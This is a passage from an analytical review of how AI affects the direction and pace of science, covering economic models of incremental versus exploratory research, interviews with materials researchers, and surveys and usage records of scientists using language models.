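as long as d is no more than 3q. The first term counts the questions between the old frontier and the new one, and the second subtracts the cost of remaining uncertainty about them. The value peaks at 3q. Since distant research also costs more, scientists choose a distance between 2q and 3q. Society would be better off if they went further, because they ignore the help that their discoveries give to later researchers.

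Gans then gives the decision-makers an AI tool that perfectly answers any question lying between two known points, as long as the gap between them is no larger than the tool's range. It is no help with other questions. A discovery within that range of the frontier is now worth the full d, with nothing subtracted for uncertainty, while the value of a discovery further away is unchanged.

The effect on scientists depends on the range. The table shows what they would do if q were 10 and research cost almost nothing.

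| AI's range | Distance the scientist chooses | Value of the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30 | 15 |
| 10 | 30 | 15 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 |

If the AI's range is 10, the scientist ignores it, because a discovery close enough for the AI to fill the whole gap would be worth only 10. If the range is 20, the scientist does better by stopping at 20, where the AI can fill the whole gap, than by going to 30, where it can't. Gans calls this "working to the AI". AI leads the scientist to go further than before only when its range exceeds 30. So as AI improves, research becomes less adventurous at first and more adventurous later.

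Gans limits the middle case to research that is not too expensive, but his equations imply that it occurs however expensive the research is. An AI tool whose range exactly matched a scientist's usual distance would make the same discovery more valuable for the same effort, so the scientist would still gain by adapting to a tool with a slightly shorter range.

He considers the shorter steps efficient because they immediately lead to better decisions. But he also finds that a planner who cared about future research would switch to shorter steps only once AI was better than it is when scientists switch. So for a range of AI abilities, scientists become more cautious than is good for science. With better AI than that, they choose the same step length as the planner.

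AI also makes some gaps between known points more worth filling. If the AI's range is 25 and two known points are 40 apart, one discovery in the middle creates two gaps of 20, and the AI can answer every question in both. Gans therefore suggests that funders occasionally support discoveries up to twice the AI's range away, since one later discovery would make the whole area usable.

All of this concerns AI used by people who apply science. In a newer abstract, Gans also considers AI that helps scientists. If it interpolates, it lowers the cost of research inside established areas, so it encourages scientists to consolidate what they know, possibly in separate pockets. This case is more relevant to most AI tools in laboratories, and he finds no reversal in favour of novelty in it. Some tools serve both groups. A biologist may use a predicted protein structure to plan an experiment, while a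 drug company uses it to decide which molecule to develop.

In Gans's model, even the most adventurous scientists only extend the line of questions, and all the earlier answers on it remain true. The model cannot represent a discovery that makes people abandon the line and ask different questions. It can show how AI affects the ambition of research, but linking ambition to disruption requires other evidence.

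### Why more exploration can mean slower growth

*Growth in AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) models the whole economy and finds that more adventurous research does not necessarily bring faster growth. AI that can bridge only small gaps between known points encourages incremental research, which makes knowledge denser. If dense knowledge makes further research easier, growth rises. AI that can bridge large gaps encourages exploration, which spreads knowledge more thinly, so later researchers have less nearby to build on. Growth can then slow, despite the direct benefits of AI.

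This implies that a monopoly in AI could benefit society, because a monopolist would restrict the use of AI and so prevent too much exploration. Competition between AI providers would make the distortion worse.

In a different abstract of the same paper, however, Gans reported nearly the opposite result, that AI with broad coverage speeds up long-run growth and AI with limited coverage holds back new ideas. The conclusion seems to depend on how much research productivity relies on dense knowledge, which nobody has measured well enough to choose between the two versions. Because the kind of research and the rate of growth can move in opposite directions, evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

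### Distant combinations and short monopolies

Bazzichi and colleagues study companies instead of individual scientists, and their main addition is competition. A company chooses how distant the ideas it combines will be. Distant combinations succeed less often but yield more. The rate of success is

p = p0 × exp(−βd/(λ0 + λα))

where

- d is the distance between the ideas;
- α is the share of research tasks that AI does;
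- p0 is the rate of success at distance 0;
- β is how quickly the rate falls with distance;
- λ0 is the ability to combine distant ideas without AI;
- λ is how much AI adds to that ability.

In the baseline, β and λ0 are both 1, and λ is 2. The table gives the resulting success rates as percentages of the rate at distance 0.

| Distance | No AI | AI does half the tasks | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
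| 0 | 100% | 100% | none |
| 1 | 37% | 61% | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 14% | 37% | 2.7 times |
| 3 | 5% | 22% | 4.5 times |

The model assumes that AI helps most with the most distant ideas. In the baseline, doubling the distance also makes the gain from a success about 1.5 times as large. If nothing else changed, companies would respond to AI by attempting more distant combinations.

But AI helps their rivals too. A successful company has a monopoly on its product until someone else innovates, and the value of that monopoly is

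annual profit / (r + H)

where r is the interest rate used to discount future profits, 5% in the simulations, and H is the number of innovations a year in the economy. If rivals displace the leader every twenty years on average, the monopoly is worth ten years' profit. If they do so every five years, it is worth only four. AI raises H by making each attempt more likely to succeed, and by making attempts cheaper, which draws more companies into research. In the baseline, AI costs a fifth as much as people for the same work, so automating half the tasks cuts the cost of an attempt by 55%.

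Shorter monopolies alone would not make companies cautious, because they would reduce the rewards for near and distant successes by the same proportion. The result also depends on the assumption that a distant success creates more opportunities for others than a near one does. A company that opens up a new field attracts competitors, who displace it sooner than if it had made a small improvement. This danger matters more when AI has already made innovation fast.

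In the baseline simulation, the distance companies choose rises until AI does about 80% of the tasks and then falls, while growth rises throughout. In an alternative simulation, distant successes bring larger gains but also more opportunities for rivals, and companies interfere less with each other. The chosen distance then peaks when AI does about 25% of the tasks, and growth peaks when it does about 70%.

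The positions of these peaks are a poor guide to how much AI changes research. With the baseline values, solving the equations gives a distance of about 0.10 without AI, 0.193 at the peak and 0.191 when AI does nearly everything. The fall from the peak is only about 1%, and companies still explore almost twice as far as they would without AI. With the alternative values, the distance is about 0.10 without AI, 0.15 at the peak and 0.04 when AI does nearly everything, so companies retreat substantially towards nearby ideas. Even so, growth falls by less than a tenth from its peak and remains about seven times as high as it would be without AI. Bazzichi and colleagues chose the values as illustrations rather than estimating them from data, so the model shows that a large retreat is possible but not how likely it is.

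The reversal disappears if distant successes create no more opportunities for rivals than nearby ones do. In that case, more automation always leads to more distant combinations. The reversal also disappears in the simulations when research is very crowded, because extra companies then mostly hinder one another and the rate of innovation rises less. If AI keeps getting cheaper relative to people, more companies enter, and they choose shorter distances than they would at a constant relative price, but growth is faster.

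The model implies that private research is usually too incremental, whether or not there is a reversal, because a company counts the opportunities it creates for rivals as a loss, although they benefit everyone else. Bazzichi and colleagues prove that, if automation and the number of companies stay the same, society would gain from slightly more distant research whenever a single discovery adds less than about 172% to the stock of knowledge. Hardly any discovery could add that much. The researchers suggest that longer or stronger protection for innovators could encourage more ambitious projects. But the model leaves out licensing and legal disputes over follow-up inventions, so it can't show how far such protection should go.

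The argument fits companies that compete for temporary monopolies, such as software firms, better than it fits universities. Academics gain citations and prestige when others build on their work, so the opportunities for follow-on research that deter a company could attract a professor. If both groups used the same AI tools, companies might move toward ideas closer to existing knowledge while universities explored more distant ones.

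### When AI filters out something useful

AI could also affect innovation by changing what researchers read. In Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, AI condenses existing knowledge, and people then combine what is left into new ideas. The amount that reaches a researcher is

refined knowledge = existing knowledge / level of AI

Better AI therefore leaves researchers with less to read. Research productivity is highest with an intermediate amount of refined knowledge, because people with too little don't have enough material to combine and people with too much are overwhelmed.

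In the model by Mi and colleagues, the effect of faster AI progress on research productivity depends on how much refined knowledge the economy has, and AI progress also changes that amount. When refined knowledge is very scarce, faster AI progress increases the amount, which raises research productivity. When it is very abundant, faster AI progress reduces the overload, which also helps. In a middle range, which Mi and colleagues call the "AI trap", researchers could still use more knowledge, but faster AI progress leaves them with less.

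They illustrate the danger with grooves that engineers designed for space shuttle runways and road builders later used to stop cars skidding. An AI tool for road builders might have discarded documents about spacecraft as irrelevant. The model measures how much progress researchers make, not which kind, but the example involves combining ideas from distant fields. A filter that judges relevance by what has been useful before is most likely to remove ideas from other fields.

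In the trap, AI "slows innovation" only in the sense that research productivity falls, so each researcher achieves less. Long-run economic growth does not fall. It equals the rate of AI progress divided by a constant, whatever happens to research productivity, and the economy employs more researchers to make up for their lower productivity. If AI progress became 10% faster and research productivity fell by 5%, growth would be 10% higher but would require about 16% more researchers.

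That formula is also the model's weakest point. It implies that long-run growth requires progress in AI, although economies grew for two centuries before AI existed. The model makes more sense if "AI" includes earlier ways of organising knowledge, such as encyclopaedias and search engines, but then it is less clear what is special about the present. The model's account of filtering doesn't depend on the formula and is easier to believe.

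### Interpolation and the evidence that could overturn it

Gans's results depend most on the assumption that AI can interpolate but not extrapolate. Mi and colleagues make a related assumption, that people create new ideas. In his April 2026 talk *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl described current AI similarly, leaving extrapolation to people.

Oettl also adopts Demis Hassabis's three conditions for AI to do well. Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, looks for problems with too many combinations to check one by one, a clear measure of success, and enough real or simulated data. The second condition gives sustaining innovation an advantage unrelated to distance, because people can usually tell an AI system which improvement they want, while a new paradigm may change what counts as an improvement. Agrawal and colleagues similarly expect AI's benefits to differ between biology, which has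 plenty of data, and physics, which has few anomalies (results that existing theory can't explain).

However, Gans's model makes interpolation look more limiting than it is, because it places ideas on a single line. Real ideas differ in many ways at once, so there can be unexplored territory between two well-known fields. Econophysics, for example, applies methods from physics to financial markets. An AI system that only filled gaps could have proposed it, if it could bridge a wide enough gap. Such a system could not supply a concept that neither field contained. So even if AI never learned to extrapolate, it could still combine ideas from distant fields, and some of those combinations could be very valuable.

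Hassabis has proposed a test of whether AI can do more than this. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Oettl reported that current AI could not. Success would be strong evidence against the assumption, but not quite decisive, because general relativity was itself partly a distant combination. Einstein took much of his mathematics from existing work in geometry. Discoveries that AI systems have already made offer a more immediate test.

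If AI could extrapolate reliably, Gans's three cases would no longer hold. Decision-makers could get answers beyond the last known point, so scientists would have less reason to match their work to the AI's range. AI for scientists would make it easier to expand knowledge as well as deepen it, so the prediction that it favours consolidation would fail.

The model of competing companies would still hold, because its reversal comes from rivalry and not from any limit on what AI can do. It would be weakened by evidence that companies that open up new fields keep their lead at least as long as companies that make small improvements, since that would remove the reason for the reversal. It would also be weakened if AI turned out to help more with nearby combinations than with distant ones, because companies would then become more cautious from the start, with no adventurous phase to reverse. Researchers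 could test the AI trap by having some people read an AI system's selection of papers and others read more widely, then comparing how many useful ideas each group took from outside its own field.

In all these models, people choose the projects, and they respond to profits, careers or the needs of decision-makers. AI agents that chose their own research questions would not have those motives unless someone built them in. The balance between refinement and exploration would then depend on the goals and budgets that developers and laboratories set, and a laboratory that wanted more exploration could assign more of its agents to it.

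## Interviews with manufacturing and materials researchers

The economic models depend on facts about laboratories, such as which tasks AI does well and what happens to the time it saves. Nelson and colleagues gathered some of these facts through interviews, which led them to expect mainly sustaining innovation from AI. But the interviews record what researchers said about their work and AI's limits, so they don't directly measure the rate of sustaining or disruptive innovation (in the paradigm sense).

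### Testing designs on stand-ins

Nelson and colleagues treat technological change as a process of variation and selection. People try new designs and ways of working, keep those that serve their purposes better, and then copy and vary them. Unlike in biology, much of the variation is deliberate, but designers often can't tell beforehand which variations will succeed, so progress depends on how quickly and cheaply they can test them.

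Walter Vincenti, a historian of engineering, described how aircraft designers made testing cheaper. Test-flying every new wing shape would have been slow, expensive and dangerous, so during the twentieth century engineers learned to try out scale models in wind tunnels first, and later to calculate the airflow on computers. Testing a model or other stand-in before the real thing is called vicarious trial. Similarly, the only way to test a drug was once to give it to a person, but researchers now start with computer analyses, cells in dishes and animals. Aircraft still need test flights and drugs still need trials in patients, but fewer bad designs get that far.

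John Nelson, the lead author, had earlier listed seven characteristics that make a technology easier or harder to improve, two of which are relevant to AI. One is whether cheap and reliable vicarious trials are available, as they have been in metallurgy, telecommunications and other fast-moving fields. The other is how much of the work machines do, because people can modify, compare and copy a machine more easily than a human skill. A laboratory can send a copy of its improved software to every other laboratory, while a skilled technician has to train each successor. In research, relying more on machines helps mostly by improving vicarious trials, so the main question for the interviews was whether AI makes these trials cheaper, more reliable or more widely available.

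### The interviewees

In May 2024, Nelson and colleagues used a publication database to find the ten American universities that had published the most on AI in manufacturing. They contacted researchers there by email and approached others at two conferences. Of the 214 people they asked, 34 agreed, and they later excluded two whose main fields were smart cities and engineering education. The response rate was 39% in person and 13% to 14% by email.

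The remaining 32 were all academics at American universities. Nineteen were full or associate professors, four were women, and 14 worked at Georgia Tech, where all four interviewers were based at the time. The interviewers found no systematic difference between the answers from Georgia Tech and the rest. Most conversations lasted between 30 and 75 minutes and followed a list of questions, with room to pursue other points. The team sorted the transcripts by theme, gave more weight to views that several people shared and nobody disputed, and sent drafts to the interviewees for correction.

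Nelson and colleagues published the results as a working paper in November 2025. Nelson's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists a talk about the interviews on 16 May 2025, so most of them probably took place in the year before that talk and reflect materials researchers' experience of AI at that time.

Everyone in the sample had used AI in research. Their accounts are good evidence of how the tools work and where they go wrong, but poor evidence of how much AI helps the average researcher, because people who tried AI and gave it up early would have been less likely to be included.

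### Surrogate models and models without a theory

Twenty-four of the 32 interviewees used AI to model materials, parts or production processes. Some of them already had a good theory but found the calculations slow. Density functional theory, for example, uses quantum mechanics to work out a material's properties from its atoms, and a single calculation can take many hours. Researchers can run such a simulation many times, then train a machine-learning model on the inputs and outputs. This surrogate model estimates the simulation's answer without solving the equations. One interviewee reported that surrogates made predictions 100 times faster, and in some cases 100,000 times.

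Other interviewees had no adequate theory for a model to imitate. A factory machine may have many sensors but no known equation linking their readings to its condition. One interviewee trained a model to make that link and found it useful, but disliked having no explanation of how it worked. Another measured the thickness of thin layers by bouncing pulses of radiation off them and using AI to interpret the echoes. When two layers are close together, their echoes overlap and look like one, but a trained model could detect the subtle differences. In hybrid approaches, researchers keep the equations from physics and use AI only to correct the remaining error.

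A surrogate is easier to check than a model built where no theory exists, because its users can run the original simulation on a few cases and compare the answers. Without a theory, they have to compare the model with physical experiments. Nelson and colleagues therefore describe AI as an extra rung on a ladder of tests, in which each rung is more expensive and more reliable than the one below it. AI sits below simulation where there is a theory, and directly below physical trials where there isn't.

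One interviewee described a search for new materials in which a machine-learning model screens tens of thousands of candidates, and density functional theory then tests about a hundred of the best. Suppose there are 20,000 candidates, each simulation takes ten hours, and the model is 1,000 times as fast. Simulating every candidate would take 200,000 hours. Screening them with the model would take 200 hours and simulating the best hundred would take 1,000, so the whole search would take 1,200 hours and be about 167 times as fast.

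The hundred simulations are now the bottleneck, so even with a surrogate 100,000 times as fast as the simulation, the search would take 1,002 hours. The time needed to produce training data matters more than the surrogate's speed. If researchers had to run 2,000 simulations to train the surrogate, they would need another 20,000 hours, and the search would be only about nine times as fast as before. They could make up much of that time by reusing the surrogate in later searches.

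The surrogate doesn't have to be very accurate, either. Suppose 50 of the 20,000 candidates are good and the surrogate places 30 of them in its top hundred. Simulating that hundred is far better than simulating a hundred chosen at random, which would usually include no good ones. The drawback is that nobody looks at the other 20 good candidates, some of which may be good for reasons the surrogate missed.

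None of this shortens the physical work of making and testing the selected candidates, although selecting better ones may reduce the number of physical tests.

### Where the savings go

The table shows how many interviewees raised the main benefits and problems.

| Point raised | Interviewees, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Better trade-off between accuracy and speed or cost | 26 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable predictions | 24 |
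| Less computing time | 17 |
| Solutions to problems they could not solve before | 16 |
| AI is easy to misuse | 13 |
| Models are hard to interpret | 11 |
| No savings yet in their own research | 9 |
| Computation in place of some experiments | 8 |
| AI cannot develop new theory | 5 |

At least 18 of the 32 interviewees must have mentioned both a better trade-off and poor accuracy, since the numbers who mentioned each add up to 50. The sample therefore did not divide into enthusiasts and sceptics. The overlap makes sense for a tool used mainly for quick, rough answers.

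The 16 researchers who could solve new problems may have gained more than a measure of time saved can show, because if no practical method existed before, there is no earlier time to compare with. However, the examples are mostly of better measurement or prediction within an established field, so they are valuable but sustaining innovations.

Interviewees who complained about misuse said that colleagues apply AI to problems that simpler methods would solve, or trust its results too readily. One compared the fashion for AI with an earlier one for genetic algorithms, an optimisation method that imitates evolution and suits only some problems. Another pointed out that researchers also misuse conventional simulations when they like the answer. Some of the problem is therefore older than AI, but AI gives people more opportunities to make the mistake because it produces plausible numbers with little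 effort.

Nine people said that AI had not yet saved them any resources, and at least three of them had also reported a better trade-off. One interviewee's experience helps explain how both can be true. This researcher lets a model choose each batch of experiments based on the results of the last, which cuts the number of experiments or simulations needed by 30% to 50%. But planning how to collect and analyse the data takes extra work, which cancels out the saving. For example, if a project took 20 weeks of preparation and 40 weeks of experiments, doubling the preparation and halving the experiments would leave the total at 60 weeks. The interviewee hoped that general methods would eventually remove the extra preparation, in which case the project would take 40 weeks.

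Some extra work may last longer. In *The digitalisation paradox of everyday scientific labour*, Ribeiro, Meckin and colleagues (2023) studied synthetic biology, in which scientists redesign organisms to make products such as drugs and fertilisers. They observed scientists at work, interviewed them and carried out a survey. Robots moved the samples and machine learning helped to analyse the results, but people had to check, standardise and share the data, and to prepare, supervise and repair the robots.

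The University of Manchester's *How are everyday scientific practices influenced by automation and digitalization?* distinguishes amplification, an increase in the time that scientists' chores take, from diversification, a change in the kinds of chores. In *When AI complicates our work instead of simplifying it*, Ribeiro explains that automation let scientists test more hypotheses and more variations of each experiment, which produced more data to check. Managers often didn't notice the added work because they spent less time in the laboratory. The scientists who did it rated their workloads as heavier than their managers'.

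More chores don't necessarily mean slower research. If a laboratory ran five times as many experiments and spent twice as long on upkeep, each experiment would need less upkeep than before. But the finding supports Bronwyn Hall's objection to models with a fixed list of tasks, since a list drawn up before the robots arrived would have left out the work of maintaining them. It is also consistent with the interviews about preparation, though the two studies aren't fully independent because Philip Shapira worked on both. Neither study shows how much of the new work AI could take over. Software that reliably checked and standardised data would remove some of the chores, but people would still have to repair broken robots.

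### Why interviewees doubted that AI would be disruptive

Many interviewees said that a machine-learning model is reliable only on cases similar to its training examples. One contrasted this with Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration, which works for both a golf ball and a planet. Another had seen simulations of moving atoms run normally for 500,000 steps and then reach an arrangement unlike anything in the training data. An atom's speed would suddenly jump from metres to kilometres per second, which ruined the simulation.

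Five interviewees said AI cannot develop new scientific theory. Nelson and colleagues also doubt that it can, because the great theories of the past applied to things nobody had in mind when they were developed. Germ theory, for example, led to sterilisation, pasteurisation and the systematic development of vaccines, which would have made little sense without it. A neural network trained on titanium alloys is a large array of numbers adjusted to fit those alloys, and Nelson and colleagues think it unlikely that it could yield new ideas about biology or economics.

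People could still develop theory if AI couldn't, but some interviewees worried that AI would make people less likely to find something new. One of them imagined developing an alloy by making three or five samples instead of 100,000 and letting a model choose the final composition. The result might be good enough, but the researcher would never see the samples that behaved unexpectedly. Such anomalies have often led scientists to question a theory. On this argument, AI would reduce disruptive innovation by removing the experiments in which people notice that something is wrong.

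### How far models work beyond their data

Materials scientists have tested the claim about data directly. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 700 tests that each left a group of materials out of the training data. In one series, the researchers removed every compound containing a particular element, trained a model on the rest and used it to predict the formation energies of the missing compounds. Formation energy is the energy change when elements combine into a compound, and it helps to show whether the compound is stable. The researchers measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

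The models did surprisingly well. A model that represents crystals as networks of atoms scored above 0.95 for 85% of the missing elements, and a much simpler model did so for 68%. When Li and colleagues instead left out materials with a particular crystal symmetry, the best model scored above 0.95 every time.

However, they concluded that most of these tests required only interpolation. The models describe elements by properties such as electronegativity, which is how strongly an atom attracts electrons, so a compound of an element left out of the training data can still closely resemble compounds in it. The poor results came mostly from compounds whose properties were unlike those in the training data, including many compounds of hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. For these compounds, more training data or longer training helped little and sometimes made the predictions worse. A model could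 still be useful for screening them. The network model overestimated the energies of oxygen compounds, but its predictions had a correlation of 0.9 with the correct values, so it ranked the compounds roughly correctly.

Newer models have a similar limit. In *Materials representations organize transferable supervision for chemical extrapolation*, Xiao and Tadano (2026) found that most models are nearly as accurate as usual when an unfamiliar element makes up a small fraction of a compound, but accuracy generally falls as that fraction rises. They also worked out where the successful predictions come from, using an existing AI model of crystals to rank the other elements by how similarly they behave to the unfamiliar one in compounds. For copper, the top six were silver, gold, nickel, mercury, cadmium and palladium, all from the same part of the periodic table.

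Xiao and Tadano then removed the compounds of the top six elements from the training data but kept the total number of compounds the same. In one large database, the average error in formation energy rose by 0.10 to 0.11 electronvolts per atom. This increase alone exceeds the total error of about 0.07 that Li and colleagues found for simpler models on familiar compounds from the same database. Removing the compounds of six lower-ranked elements changed the error by less than 0.005. So the models can predict the properties of an unfamiliar element's compounds mainly because they have data on closely related elements.

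The interviewees were therefore right that models fail outside their data, but the models work further from known materials than a list of the training examples would suggest. This gives researchers more room to find new materials with them, and one with an unusual combination of properties could become the basis of a new technology. The models are less likely to reveal a flaw in the underlying physics, because the databases in these tests contain calculated values, not measurements. A model that learned these values perfectly would reproduce any errors in the theory behind the calculations.

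### Whether AI can produce theory

The evidence that AI cannot develop theory is weaker. Five interviewees raised the point, but the interviewers' list of questions covered the benefits and drawbacks of AI without asking whether it could develop theory, so the interviews don't show whether the other 27 agreed. One interviewee had seen a simulation break down after 500,000 steps, but the claim about theory is a prediction, and experience with surrogate models is a narrow basis for it. Only two interviewees mentioned using general language models for programming, and two for reviewing literature.

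Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that whether AI can develop disruptive theory is still an open question. They accept that language models can draw analogies between distant fields, but think it takes experts and experiments to determine whether the analogies are any good. AI systems have since produced results that test the claim more directly, especially in 2026.

A fitted model can contain a general pattern even if nobody can read it in the model's numbers. *Reflections on the future of machine learning for materials research* (Fujinuma, DeCost and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that learned from the text of scientific papers without any labels from people. It picked up the structure of the periodic table and recommended some materials for a particular use before researchers discovered that they were suitable. This weakens the argument that a fitted model cannot contain anything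 general, although chemists already knew the periodic table, so the model had not produced a new theory. It is harder to recognise a pattern that nobody knows yet and to put it in a form that people can use elsewhere.

Fujinuma and colleagues doubted that an AI system for designing materials would have proposed the carbon nanotube, a tiny cylinder of carbon atoms, if it had learned only from structures known before nanotubes. Training a system on only those earlier structures and checking whether it proposes the nanotube would be a better test of whether AI can produce novel ideas than asking researchers for their opinions, if developers could keep later knowledge out of the training data. Hassabis has proposed a similar test using the physics of 1911.

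### The argument from missed anomalies

A more efficient search might have missed some important discoveries. Fujinuma and colleagues mention graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, which Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated during Friday-night experiments that were not necessarily connected with their main work. Hideki Shirakawa discovered a plastic film that conducts electricity after someone accidentally used a thousand times too much of one ingredient. A model trained to improve existing plastics would have been unlikely to recommend that recipe. But these examples don't show how often disruptive discoveries happen by accident, because they leave out the ones that came from planned searches.

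The alloy example also overstates how much experimental work AI replaces. Making 100,000 samples at ten a day would take 27 years, so in practice the alternative to AI is usually a much smaller set of experiments that a person has chosen. People tend to choose what has worked before. Fujinuma and colleagues cite a study of chemists who made a certain class of metal oxides and kept using the same few reagents. When researchers ran 548 random experiments, the results showed that the chemists had not yet found the best conditions.

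Even if AI does cut the number of experiments in a project, the effect on discovery depends on whether the laboratory then runs more projects. Suppose one sample in 500 behaves in a way that existing theory can't explain. A project with 200 samples would produce 0.4 anomalies on average. A laboratory that stopped after 20 samples would produce only 0.04. A laboratory that ran ten 20-sample projects instead would make 200 samples, as before, and might see more anomalies because it would cover more kinds of material. The synthetic biologists whom Ribeiro and colleagues studied were more like the second laboratory, since they ran more experiments once they had automated them.

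The choice of samples also affects how many surprises researchers find. If they make only the materials that a model confidently recommends, most will probably behave as expected. They can instead tell the software to choose experiments with uncertain outcomes, which should produce more surprises per sample. The risk of missing surprises is greatest for a company or research group that wants one good product by a deadline and has no reason to explore further.

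Anomalies are useful only if someone notices them, and Fujinuma and colleagues expect machine learning to help people do so. In one case, researchers used automated experiments and statistics to work out how traces of water affect the growth of halide perovskites, crystals used in experimental solar cells. Scientists had often discussed the effect only within their own laboratories. But software can find such a connection only if the records include the relevant variable, and people often don't record what they consider irrelevant.

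Using AI therefore creates a real risk of missing anomalies, but that outcome is avoidable. The interviews don't include counts of anomalies with and without AI. Researchers could measure the difference by comparing how many unexpected results similar laboratories record and follow up before and after adopting AI.

### Advice on funding

Nelson and colleagues recommend that governments fund AI as part of a broad programme that also supports conventional experiments, simulations and theory. They want researchers to keep the skills to use all of these, partly because someone has to judge when a model's answer is wrong.

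This is good advice even for people who expect much more from AI. Surrogate models need simulations to learn from, and promising designs still need physical tests, so cutting support for the older methods would soon limit what AI could do. If AI turned out to be bad at theory, continued support for theorists would matter even more. But a government can't use the interviews to decide how to divide its budget, because nobody in them compared what an extra million dollars would achieve in each kind of research.

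Nelson and colleagues also acknowledge that they interviewed only a small number of academics, all at major American universities and in one area of research. They call for interviews in companies, government laboratories and other fields, and for surveys of working scientists. Some such surveys now cover far more people. Nelson and colleagues also asked their interviewees whether AI had changed what they chose to research, which bears directly on the balance between refinement and exploration, but the working paper doesn't report the answers.

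## Surveys and usage records of working scientists

The 32 interviewees all worked in manufacturing and materials science. In the autumn of 2026, three companies that sell AI published larger studies covering many fields. Each study combined a survey with records of how scientists used the company's general language model.

| Company | Usage records | Researchers surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Scientific work within a sample of 15 million Gemini interactions | 637 |
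| OpenAI | 580,186 ChatGPT and Codex messages from 1,819 scientists | 251 |
| Anthropic | 207,049 Claude research sessions | 528 |

The records are good evidence of which tasks scientists give to AI, and the surveys help to show where research gets stuck. But the findings on speed are scientists' own estimates, not comparisons with similar scientists who work without AI, so they can't establish whether discoveries come faster. Neither the surveys nor the records measure disruption in any of its three senses. The closest questions they address are whether AI makes projects safer and whether it brings in ideas from other fields.

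Usage records also leave out everyone who tried AI and gave it up. OpenAI's sample is especially selective. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied members of a programme that gives academics free access to OpenAI's best models. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, applicants had to belong to a university that does a lot of research and explain what they would use the models for. About one in seven of the scientists whose messages Liao and colleagues studied also answered the survey.

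Surveys from outside the AI companies suggest that many researchers use AI but fewer are confident about it. Aiken and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 survey of researchers around the world in which 58% used AI tools in their work, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 27% thought they had enough training in the tools, and only 22% of the American respondents expected AI to improve the quality of their work. The company surveys asked mostly about speed, and researchers can expect AI to make their work faster without expecting it to make the work better.

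### What scientists use AI for

Reading and writing make up over half of the average scientist's use of OpenAI's tools. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports 27.7% for reading and acquiring knowledge and 26.9% for writing and communication. By contrast, *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026), which uses Google's records, puts data analysis and modelling at 42% of Gemini interactions and research communication at only 14%. In Anthropic's study, as PyTorchKR reports, data analysis accounted for 33.7% of Claude sessions and writing for 32%. On Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, data analysis accounted for 48.1% of sessions.

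Some of the disagreement probably comes from how the messages were counted. The companies use different categories, and Liao and colleagues average over scientists, so a scientist who sends a thousand messages counts the same as one who sends a hundred. If 90% of the first scientist's messages and 10% of the second's were about data, the average share would be 50%, but 83% of all their messages would be about data. The three sets of figures are therefore a poor guide to which product scientists prefer for which job.

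Scientists also use specialised AI models alongside general language models. The Google study, by Codreanu and colleagues, includes an inventory of 2,690 specialised models, for purposes from predicting protein structures to forecasting the weather. The scientists in its survey used such models about as much as they used coding assistants. They used language models for general analysis, programming and preparing papers, and specialised models for predictions, simulations and generating or classifying data within a field.

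Codreanu and colleagues call specialised models and language models complements, meaning each makes the other more valuable. This is plausible because a biologist who has predicted a thousand protein structures needs a program to sort through them, and a language model can write it. But the small overlap in tasks shows only that neither type has replaced the other. It would be stronger evidence if scientists used specialised models more after getting a better language model.

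Researchers also told Anthropic's economists that generating ideas and collecting data matter most, but Claude users did relatively little of either with it. Use instead follows what AI can already do, as Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) explains. Relative to the time researchers spend on them, the fifth of tasks rated highest for AI ability got two to four times as much use. The bottom fifth, which includes most physical work, got almost none.

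This is what you would expect from the bottleneck argument. However, counting sessions understates the importance of ideas, because it may take fifty messages to get the wording of a paper right and only one to suggest the experiment it reports.

The same problem affects the figure for AI doing whole projects. Requests for AI to carry out research from start to finish were only 0.4% of the average scientist's messages in the OpenAI study, but one such request could replace days of work. Heavy users also appear to hand over bigger jobs. In a separate analysis of requests from June and July 2026, OpenAI estimated how long each task would have taken a person. Among the heaviest fifth of users in each field, nearly 7% of requests were for tasks of four hours or more, compared with 3.5% among everyone else. It isn't clear whether heavy use teaches people to delegate or people with big jobs to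 delegate become heavy users.

### How much time scientists say they save

The scientists in Google's survey reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average and spending most of that time on more research. For someone with a 40-hour week, seven extra hours would mean about 17% more work, which is useful but not enormous. American research effort has grown by about 4% a year since the 1930s, so if every researcher gained that much, total effort would rise at once by as much as it normally does in four years.

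OpenAI's figure sounds much larger. Its respondents estimated that the same work, at the same quality, would take 1.9 times as long without AI, on average across eight kinds of research activity. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives a range from 1.35 times for research administration to 2.83 times for writing software.

The two estimates may be closer than they look. If the factor of 1.9 applies only to work done with AI, then each hour of that work saves 0.9 hours, and scientists would need just under eight hours of it a week to save seven. Their other work, including most of their time at the laboratory bench, would be no faster. OpenAI's respondents had applied for more access to AI, so they may benefit from it more than most.

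Neither survey measured anyone's working time. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts the reported gains because people are bad at judging their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are worse (quoted in 许, 2026, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*). Controlled experiments are a better way to measure gains because they record how long tasks take with and without AI.

Even an accurate estimate of time saved would not measure the value of work that researchers couldn't have done without AI. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) notes that it is not yet clear whether programmers use these tools to speed up work they could already do or to attempt work they couldn't do alone. For example, an ecologist who has never learned to program might use AI to analyse ten years of satellite images and say that it saved her six months, but without AI she would never have started. "Six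 months saved" is not a sensible way to describe the value of that analysis, which may be large and may even exceed the value of the time she saved elsewhere.

### Time spent checking

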